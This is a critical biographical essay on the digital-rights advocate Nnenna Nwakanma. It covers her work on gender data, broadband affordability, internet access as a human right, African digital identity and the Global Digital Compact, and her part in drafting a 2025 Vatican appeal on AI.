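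Team Mafubo won the first prize of $10,000 for an application that would link maternity wards so that staff could see which ones had beds and equipment. Apata (2016), who heads the non-profit behind it, gives the reason in *The case for gender data from Côte d'Ivoire*: for every 100,000 live births in the country, 614 women died in childbirth or within two months, and the data needed to reduce that number were often out of date. Second prize went to jewellery with a scannable code containing the wearer's medical details, and third to a system for mapping reports of gender-based violence.

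The Web Foundation's *Mafubo win the first gender data competition in Abidjan* (2016) lists promoting the use of open government data among the competition's aims. The top three teams all planned to collect new data instead, which suggests that the government had little useful data to release. Much of the data they wanted was sensitive, such as women's medical histories and reports of violence, so they could publish it only after removing anything that identified a person.

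Six months after the final, some projects were still going. Johnson (2017), in *Gender Data Solutions Go Local*, reported that Mafubo was seeking money and talking to the ministry for women. The violence map was running, and Kalanda, a text-message service that answers questions about reproductive health, had 13,300 registered users. Johnson was a consultant to one of the organisers, so she had reason to pick the successful projects.

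Vaughn (2017) was franker about the problems in *Seven Lessons Learned from Launching Our First Gender Data Competition*. She worked for the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US government aid agency that backed the competition. She wrote that four months had been too short, that the competition had gone over budget, and that the organisers could do little for the winners beyond the prize money. She advised anyone planning a similar event to budget $250,000, ten times what the winners received.

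*Nnenna Nwakanma*, a biography from the Open Government Partnership, says she "pioneered" TechMousso. Vaughn praised her by name as part of a strong Ivorian team and wrote that the foundation had led the work in the country. But at the launch, the Web Foundation described itself as "supporting" the project alongside the American agency and Data2X, a gender-data programme of the UN Foundation. Nwakanma was clearly one of the project's main local organisers, but the idea may not have been hers.

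### The price of getting online

When Nwakanma joined the foundation, the UN's Broadband Commission considered broadband affordable if a 500-megabyte plan cost less than 5 per cent of average monthly income. In 2016 A4AI proposed a stricter target, "1 for 2", meaning one gigabyte of mobile data for at most 2 per cent of that income. A4AI's *Redefining Broadband Affordability* (2016) used South Africa as an example to explain why a stricter target was needed.

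Average income in South Africa was US$6,790 in 2014, or about $566 a month. A mobile connection cost 1.48 per cent of that, roughly $8.40, so the country easily met the UN target. But 60 per cent of South Africans earned less than half the average, and A4AI estimated that most people paid between 6 and 19 per cent of their income. Someone on half the average would pay about 3 per cent, so that range describes people on a quarter of the average or less. The new target would cap the price of a gigabyte at 2 per cent of average monthly income, or about $11.30.

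A4AI argued that at this price even the poorest fifth could afford a basic connection, but later South African figures make that doubtful. ITWeb reported that a gigabyte there cost 1.4 per cent of average income, well within the target, but nearly 12 per cent of the income of the poorest fifth. If the price rose to the target's limit of 2 per cent of average income, the poorest fifth would pay about 17 per cent of theirs. A4AI knew that averages hide inequality, but used them because few countries publish good data on income distribution.

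Nigeria, Ghana and the West African regional bloc ECOWAS adopted the target, and the UN commission lowered its own limit to 2 per cent in January 2018. A4AI later raised its target from one gigabyte to five. By 2025, 130 of the 205 economies with data met the 2 per cent limit for mobile broadband, according to ITU's *Internet access prices continue to fall* (2025). In nine out of ten low-income economies, however, five gigabytes still cost more than 10 per cent of average monthly income (ITU, 2025).

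Nwakanma spoke for this campaign from Bali onwards. In The Hague in April 2015, she called for urgent action on the prices that kept 60 per cent of the world offline, according to the Web Foundation's *All of the people, all of the Internet, all of the time* (2015). But A4AI existed before she joined the foundation, had its own policy staff, and published the 2016 proposal without naming an author. The change in the UN target is therefore A4AI's achievement, to which she contributed as an advocate.

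A low price does not help much if the connection is too slow or the only device is borrowed. A4AI therefore set four minimum conditions for "meaningful connectivity": daily use, a smartphone, a 4G-speed connection, and unlimited broadband at home, work or a place of study. In the podcast, Nwakanma shortened this to the right device, the right speed and enough connectivity. Neither version covers skills, although her father went two weeks without email because he did not know how passwords work.

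Web We Want and the Contract for the Web were broader. Web We Want was already part of Nwakanma's job description when the foundation hired her, though the podcast's host described her as "behind" it. She used its name for almost everything she wanted from the web, including privacy, safety, equal access for women and rural people, and an end to shutdowns.

Berners-Lee and the foundation published the Contract in 2019. It has nine principles, three each for governments, companies and citizens. Governments promise to help everyone connect, to keep the whole internet available all the time, and to respect people's privacy. Companies promise affordable access, respect for personal data, and technology that supports "the best in humanity". Citizens promise to create, treat others civilly and fight for the web. The second promise for governments closely resembles Nwakanma's slogan from The Hague,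 "all of the people, all of the Internet, all of the time", but this does not prove that she wrote it. Signing is voluntary, so a government that breaks a promise risks only embarrassment.

### Access as a human right

Nwakanma told the podcast that access to the web and the internet should be a human right, though she admitted that the UN had not yet agreed. Her main reason was that the internet lets people without power speak, organise and challenge those who have it. In her view, people who benefit from injustice lose something when others gain a voice, so they try to stop it, and a shutdown is evidence of how much the internet threatens them. She added that she had been threatened and that some countries, which she did not name, had blacklisted her for what she had said.

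Her other reason was the pandemic. She asked what would have become of humanity in those two years without the internet. Where schools and offices had moved online, people without a connection lost access to education and work, which are already human rights.

Vint Cerf, who shared the platform with her in São Paulo, had made the best-known case against a right to internet access in *The New York Times* in 2012. He argued that technology enables rights but is not a right itself. People once needed a horse to earn a living, but their right was to earn a living, not to own a horse. Nwakanma did not answer him directly, but her pandemic argument is a partial reply. If people need a connection to exercise several of their rights, denying them a connection violates those rights, whether or not access is called a right itself. Cerf could accept that and still say that those rights will outlast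 the technology people now need to exercise them.

Cost is a harder objection. A government can respect a right not to be cut off by leaving the network alone, but a right to be connected obliges somebody to pay for masts, cables and subsidies, often in countries that are short of clinics. Nwakanma tended to treat the two as one demand. In 2016 the UN Human Rights Council condemned deliberate disruptions of access but did not require states to connect everyone. A4AI's price target is the closest she had to an answer, since it turns a vague duty into a number and relies largely on making access cheaper.

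Governments usually justify shutdowns by citing security, false rumours or cheating in examinations. Nwakanma had already answered the security argument in Bali, where she refused to accept protection as an excuse for rashly expanding surveillance. She conceded that misinformation was real and asked users, governments and companies to share responsibility for reducing it. But her theory explains shutdowns during elections much better than those during school examinations, because it is not obvious whose privileges teenagers threaten by being online.

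The theory also leaves out the companies that profit from keeping people connected. Nwakanma told the podcast that Facebook, Google and Amazon had become powerful enough to be countries. These companies gain from inequality too, but they would never want a shutdown. Getting more people online may give them a voice and also make the companies even more powerful.

She thought none of this would change unless governments took part. After the West African Internet Governance Forum in June 2015, she wrote in *A turning point for Internet rights in Africa?* (Nwakanma, 2015) that the African Declaration on Internet Rights and Freedoms should be central to what followed. She was most pleased that, for the first time she could recall at such an African gathering, civil society groups had not just talked to each other.

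## What has she done and argued since leaving the foundation?

Nwakanma left the Web Foundation between December 2022 and the end of September 2024, when it closed, but it is unclear exactly when or why. She was still Chief Web Advocate when she spoke at a UN consultation in Nairobi on 5–6 December 2022. In a webinar on 10 September 2025, covered in Digital Watch's *African priorities for the Global Digital Compact* (2025), she referred to "my time at the World Wide Web Foundation" as past. A conference speaker page, *Nnenna Nwakanma*, still gives her old title under a banner for a May 2027 event in Togo, so such pages don't help date her departure.

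The foundation's co-founders, Berners-Lee and Leith (2024), announced in a public letter that the board had decided to wind the foundation down, which would let Berners-Lee focus on Solid, his project to let people keep their personal data in stores they control. They also thought the original work was largely done. About one in five people had internet access when the foundation started in 2009, and nearly 70 per cent had it by 2024, according to TechRadar's *World Wide Web Foundation closes, says "mission accomplished"*. Heise's *Fight against data silos* reported more cautiously that the founders considered their mission partly fulfilled.

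The cautious reading fits better with what Nwakanma had argued at the foundation. The 70 per cent includes people whose connection is slow, expensive or borrowed. In 2025, one of her hopes for Africa was still that in ten years she would not have to leave her compound and walk towards the street to find a 4G signal.

### Consultancy and outside roles

Nwakanma told the webinar that she now works through her own consultancy, which appears in the transcript as "Leaning.org". This is probably a mishearing of nnenna.org, the business she already had in 2009. She said she had worked on digital policy in several countries and on the UN's Global Digital Compact, and that she gives technical assistance to governments and organisations. She was also working on health data across Africa, which may be why SwissCognitive's profile, *Nnenna Nwakanma*, lists digital health first among her areas of expertise.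 She named no clients, so it is hard to judge what the consultancy has achieved.

Development Diaries' *Nigeria* reported that the dotAfrica Foundation had offered Nwakanma a seat on its new board, but it is unclear whether she accepted. The offer came while she was still Chief Web Advocate at the Web Foundation. The seat would have suited her. The dotAfrica Foundation encourages African registrars, technical groups and governments to work together, and is supposed to spend its surplus on development projects, which resembles her São Paulo proposal for domain name fees.

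The CyberPeace Institute, a Geneva organisation that helps charities defend themselves against cyberattacks, has published a biography of her but lists no position for her there. The biography mentions her recent nomination as an expert for a UN advisory body on artificial intelligence (AI), but not an appointment to it. The UN was looking for members in 2023, so the biography probably dates from about then. SwissCognitive's description of her as a "recognized UN advisor" may be another case of a biographer overstating her ties to the UN.

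In the webinar she also introduced herself as "an AI global ambassador", without saying for whom.

### Doubts about the Global Digital Compact

The UN Secretary-General proposed the Global Digital Compact in September 2021 as a set of shared principles for an open, free and secure digital future, and governments adopted it three years later. Kenya and Germany held the first of three regional consultations on the compact in Nairobi in December 2022, and asked Nwakanma to give the view from civil society. *Report on the Global Digital Compact- Africa Consultations* (Wesonga and Muhia, 2022) summarises her talk and the discussion after it.

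She supported the process and praised the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, for his openness to different groups. She said the Web Foundation had brought together about a hundred organisations interested in digital cooperation. The foundation had already held consultations in Ghana, Côte d'Ivoire, Rwanda, Burkina Faso and the United Arab Emirates, and she urged African countries to do the same nationally, locally and by sector. This fit the argument in her 2005 chapter that civil society needs recognition at home before it can have much influence abroad.

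Her main worry was that governments might adopt the compact with little or no plan for carrying it out. Gill's office had neither the mandate nor the capacity to do it for them in Africa. Wesonga and Muhia wrote of her "repeated trauma" from earlier processes that had not led to concrete policy solutions. She gave the Digital Solidarity Fund and the internet governance forums as examples. In 2005 she had passed on the fund's promises without questioning them, and its failure had evidently made her more wary.

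A Kenyan official then asked what had become of the fund and whether it was achieving its aims. It had closed nearly fourteen years earlier, but Wesonga and Muhia recorded no answer from Nwakanma. Instead, she defended the forums, saying that their discussions lead to action, especially in side meetings and small working groups that make precise recommendations. This is hard to reconcile with what she had just said about their lack of policy results. Perhaps she meant that the forums are good at bringing people together but bad at changing policy. That is a reasonable view, but it would mean that more forums would not solve the problem she had raised.

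She suggested that Kenya's own forum could make decisions and carry them out, unlike the UN forum, which makes no binding decisions. The Kenyan government would first have to agree to follow the forum's decisions.

She also explained internet shutdowns differently in Nairobi. In the podcast, probably about a year earlier, she had described them as the work of people protecting their privileges. Now she put more weight on ignorance, along with impunity and emotional reactions, and called for training. Training could help officials who don't know what a shutdown costs the economy, but it will do little to stop those who know and want to silence the opposition anyway.

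### A digital identity for every African

By the time of the 2025 webinar, the African Union had its own African Digital Compact. DiploFoundation, which trains people in digital diplomacy and where Nwakanma had studied, organised the webinar. The moderator, Katherine Getao, asked Nwakanma what people would be doing if the African compact succeeded.

Nwakanma wanted affordable coverage everywhere, including in villages like hers, and she wanted Africans to have the skills to earn money online as well as spend it. Her most ambitious idea was a digital identity card that would work across the continent. She already had a Nigerian one on her phone. The continental card would link a person's identity number to their driving licence and their school and hospital records. If she fell ill while travelling by road from Ghana to Nigeria, she could show the card at a public hospital and the doctor could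 look up her medical history. She wanted African governments to eventually serve each other's citizens, so that a Nigerian could use Kenya's online services.

She connected this with travel. Her passport lets her move around West Africa, but she needs visas elsewhere on the continent. She recalled that Zimbabweans once had to go to a French embassy for a visa to Côte d'Ivoire. One electronic visa she applied for was going to take a month. European officials had given her a three-year multiple-entry visa, so she was thinking of holding her birthday party in Europe, where her friends could meet more easily. In the Digital Watch transcript, she also asks what use free movement within the continent is if only outsiders benefit.

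She then listed what Britain had required for her last visa, including her fingerprints, the papers for her land and information about her children. Applicants also have to provide work contracts and six months of bank statements. She said that European governments share such data among themselves, while African governments refuse to share with each other. She added that some African countries insist that health data stay within their borders, then give the data to a charity based in France or Britain.

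Her complaint about visas is good, but it is not a strong argument for the identity card. If foreign governments collect too much about African travellers, the obvious remedy is for them to collect less. A number that links medical, school and driving records could reveal more about a person than a visa form does, and to dozens of governments. Nwakanma, who had spoken in Bali against state surveillance, said the card would help keep data safe, but did not say who would be allowed to look up which records.

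Margaret Nyambura Ndung'u, a former Kenyan cabinet secretary on the same panel, wanted designers to build in privacy, security and access for disabled people from the start. A discussion group in Nairobi in 2022 had warned that making digital identity the basis for public services shuts out marginalised people. A patient without a card might then have trouble getting treatment, which is the opposite of what Nwakanma intended.

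Moctar Yedaly, a former member of Mauritania's government, raised a more basic problem. He said that foreign operators had built most of Africa's digital infrastructure and that African governments had little idea what those operators did with the data. He also repeated Nwakanma's point from Nairobi about plans that nobody carries out, and asked why outsiders would pay to make Africa independent of them. Nwakanma had left the same funding problem open in 2005, and the panel did not solve it either.

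Her confidence in African unity had grown, however. In her talk on South–South cooperation, she had found "the South" too vague a basis for an alliance. Africa is smaller and better defined, but still very diverse. In 2025 she nonetheless called Africans "one people" and pointed out that nobody can see their borders from space.

Nwakanma also proposed dignity as a measure of success, alongside dollars and euros. To explain it, she described two runners, one who starts at the 50-metre mark and reaches 100, and another who starts from zero and reaches 60. The second runner is behind but has run further. This is a sensible way to compare countries that began with very different amounts of electricity and telephone wire. But it measures progress, and a country could make a lot of progress while treating its people badly. She did not suggest how to measure dignity itself.

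Her examples were mostly about everyday life. The Nigerian embassy in France replaced her passport in under five hours, to the disbelief of a Swiss friend, and money sent through a Nigerian bank arrives in about five seconds. Relatives who cannot read or write can now leave voice notes on WhatsApp, so they no longer depend on someone like her father to write for them.

She was partly responding to a participant who had asked whether any African country had developed significantly because of the internet. Her examples don't show whether any had. Ndung'u, who answered for Kenya, thought digitisation and economic growth were linked but admitted she had no clear research to cite.

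### Artificial intelligence and the Vatican appeal

Getao asked Nwakanma what policies Africa needed for AI, and Nwakanma replied with her account of visas and personal data. At the end, Getao passed on two more audience questions. Nwakanma did not address the one about AI safety. She answered the one about African AI by saying that there is no such thing as "an African internet or an African AI", and that Africans should talk about using the technology to address their own problems.

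This is her clearest dated statement about AI, and it is open to dispute. Amr Aljowaly of the African Union, another panellist, had called for removing bias against people of African descent from algorithms and data collection. If developers train a system mostly on material from outside Africa, it may not work well for Africans' problems or in their languages. Nwakanma herself had named language as one of the things that keep people off the internet.

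She joined the webinar from Italy, where she had come to help write a much more detailed statement. The Fratelli Tutti Foundation, a Vatican body, had assembled a working group on AI for the World Meeting on Human Fraternity, whose round tables took place on 12 September 2025 (Religion News Service, *Pope Leo urges 'covenant of humanity'*, 2025). *Our Appeal for the Future of AI (and Humans)* (LeggeZero, 2025), written by a member of the group, describes Nwakanma and others, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Abeba Birhane, going through the text line by line in the Vatican on 11 September and arguing even over commas.

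Translated (2025), an Italian company whose chief executive was in the group, also says she took part in the drafting. *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility* (2025), a repost, lists her as a drafter too. Its list may not be entirely accurate, because it includes the musician will.i.am, whom LeggeZero counts as a later supporter, but all three accounts include Nwakanma among the drafters.

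The finished appeal, *Fraternity in the age of AI*, is addressed to Pope Leo XIV and world leaders. It calls for AI to remain under human control and never make life-or-death decisions, and it opposes giving AI legal personhood or rights. It also calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public clearly consents. A binding international treaty would set the limits, and an independent institution would have the power to enforce them.

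It is harder to know how much of this is Nwakanma's own opinion. The investor Conny Boersch, another member, did not agree with every recommendation, and he writes in *What I Learned About Artificial Intelligence at the Vatican* that defence and security often caused lively debate. Nwakanma may have had reservations too, and only a day or two earlier she had passed over a direct question about AI safety. Her part in the drafting shows that she was willing to put her name to the recommendations as a whole, but a speech would be stronger evidence of her own views.

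Some of the text sounds like her. The drafters wrote a great deal about dignity, opposed any monopoly on AI's benefits, and asked companies and governments to listen to data workers and to communities that AI harms. The meeting also discussed the gap between countries with and without access to AI, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Dr Abeba Birhane joins world leaders at AI summit at the Vatican* (2025). An institution with enforcement powers is also what she had found missing from the Global Digital Compact.

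The drafters also included a right "to live free of AI", which is more surprising given that Nwakanma had spent twenty years trying to get people online. LeggeZero explains that people should have a choice, so public services would have to offer a human alternative and not penalise anyone for using it. Nwakanma could consistently support both causes, since being able to use a technology does not mean having to. But, as with her right to internet access, somebody would have to pay for the human alternative, which would be expensive where doctors and teachers are scarce.
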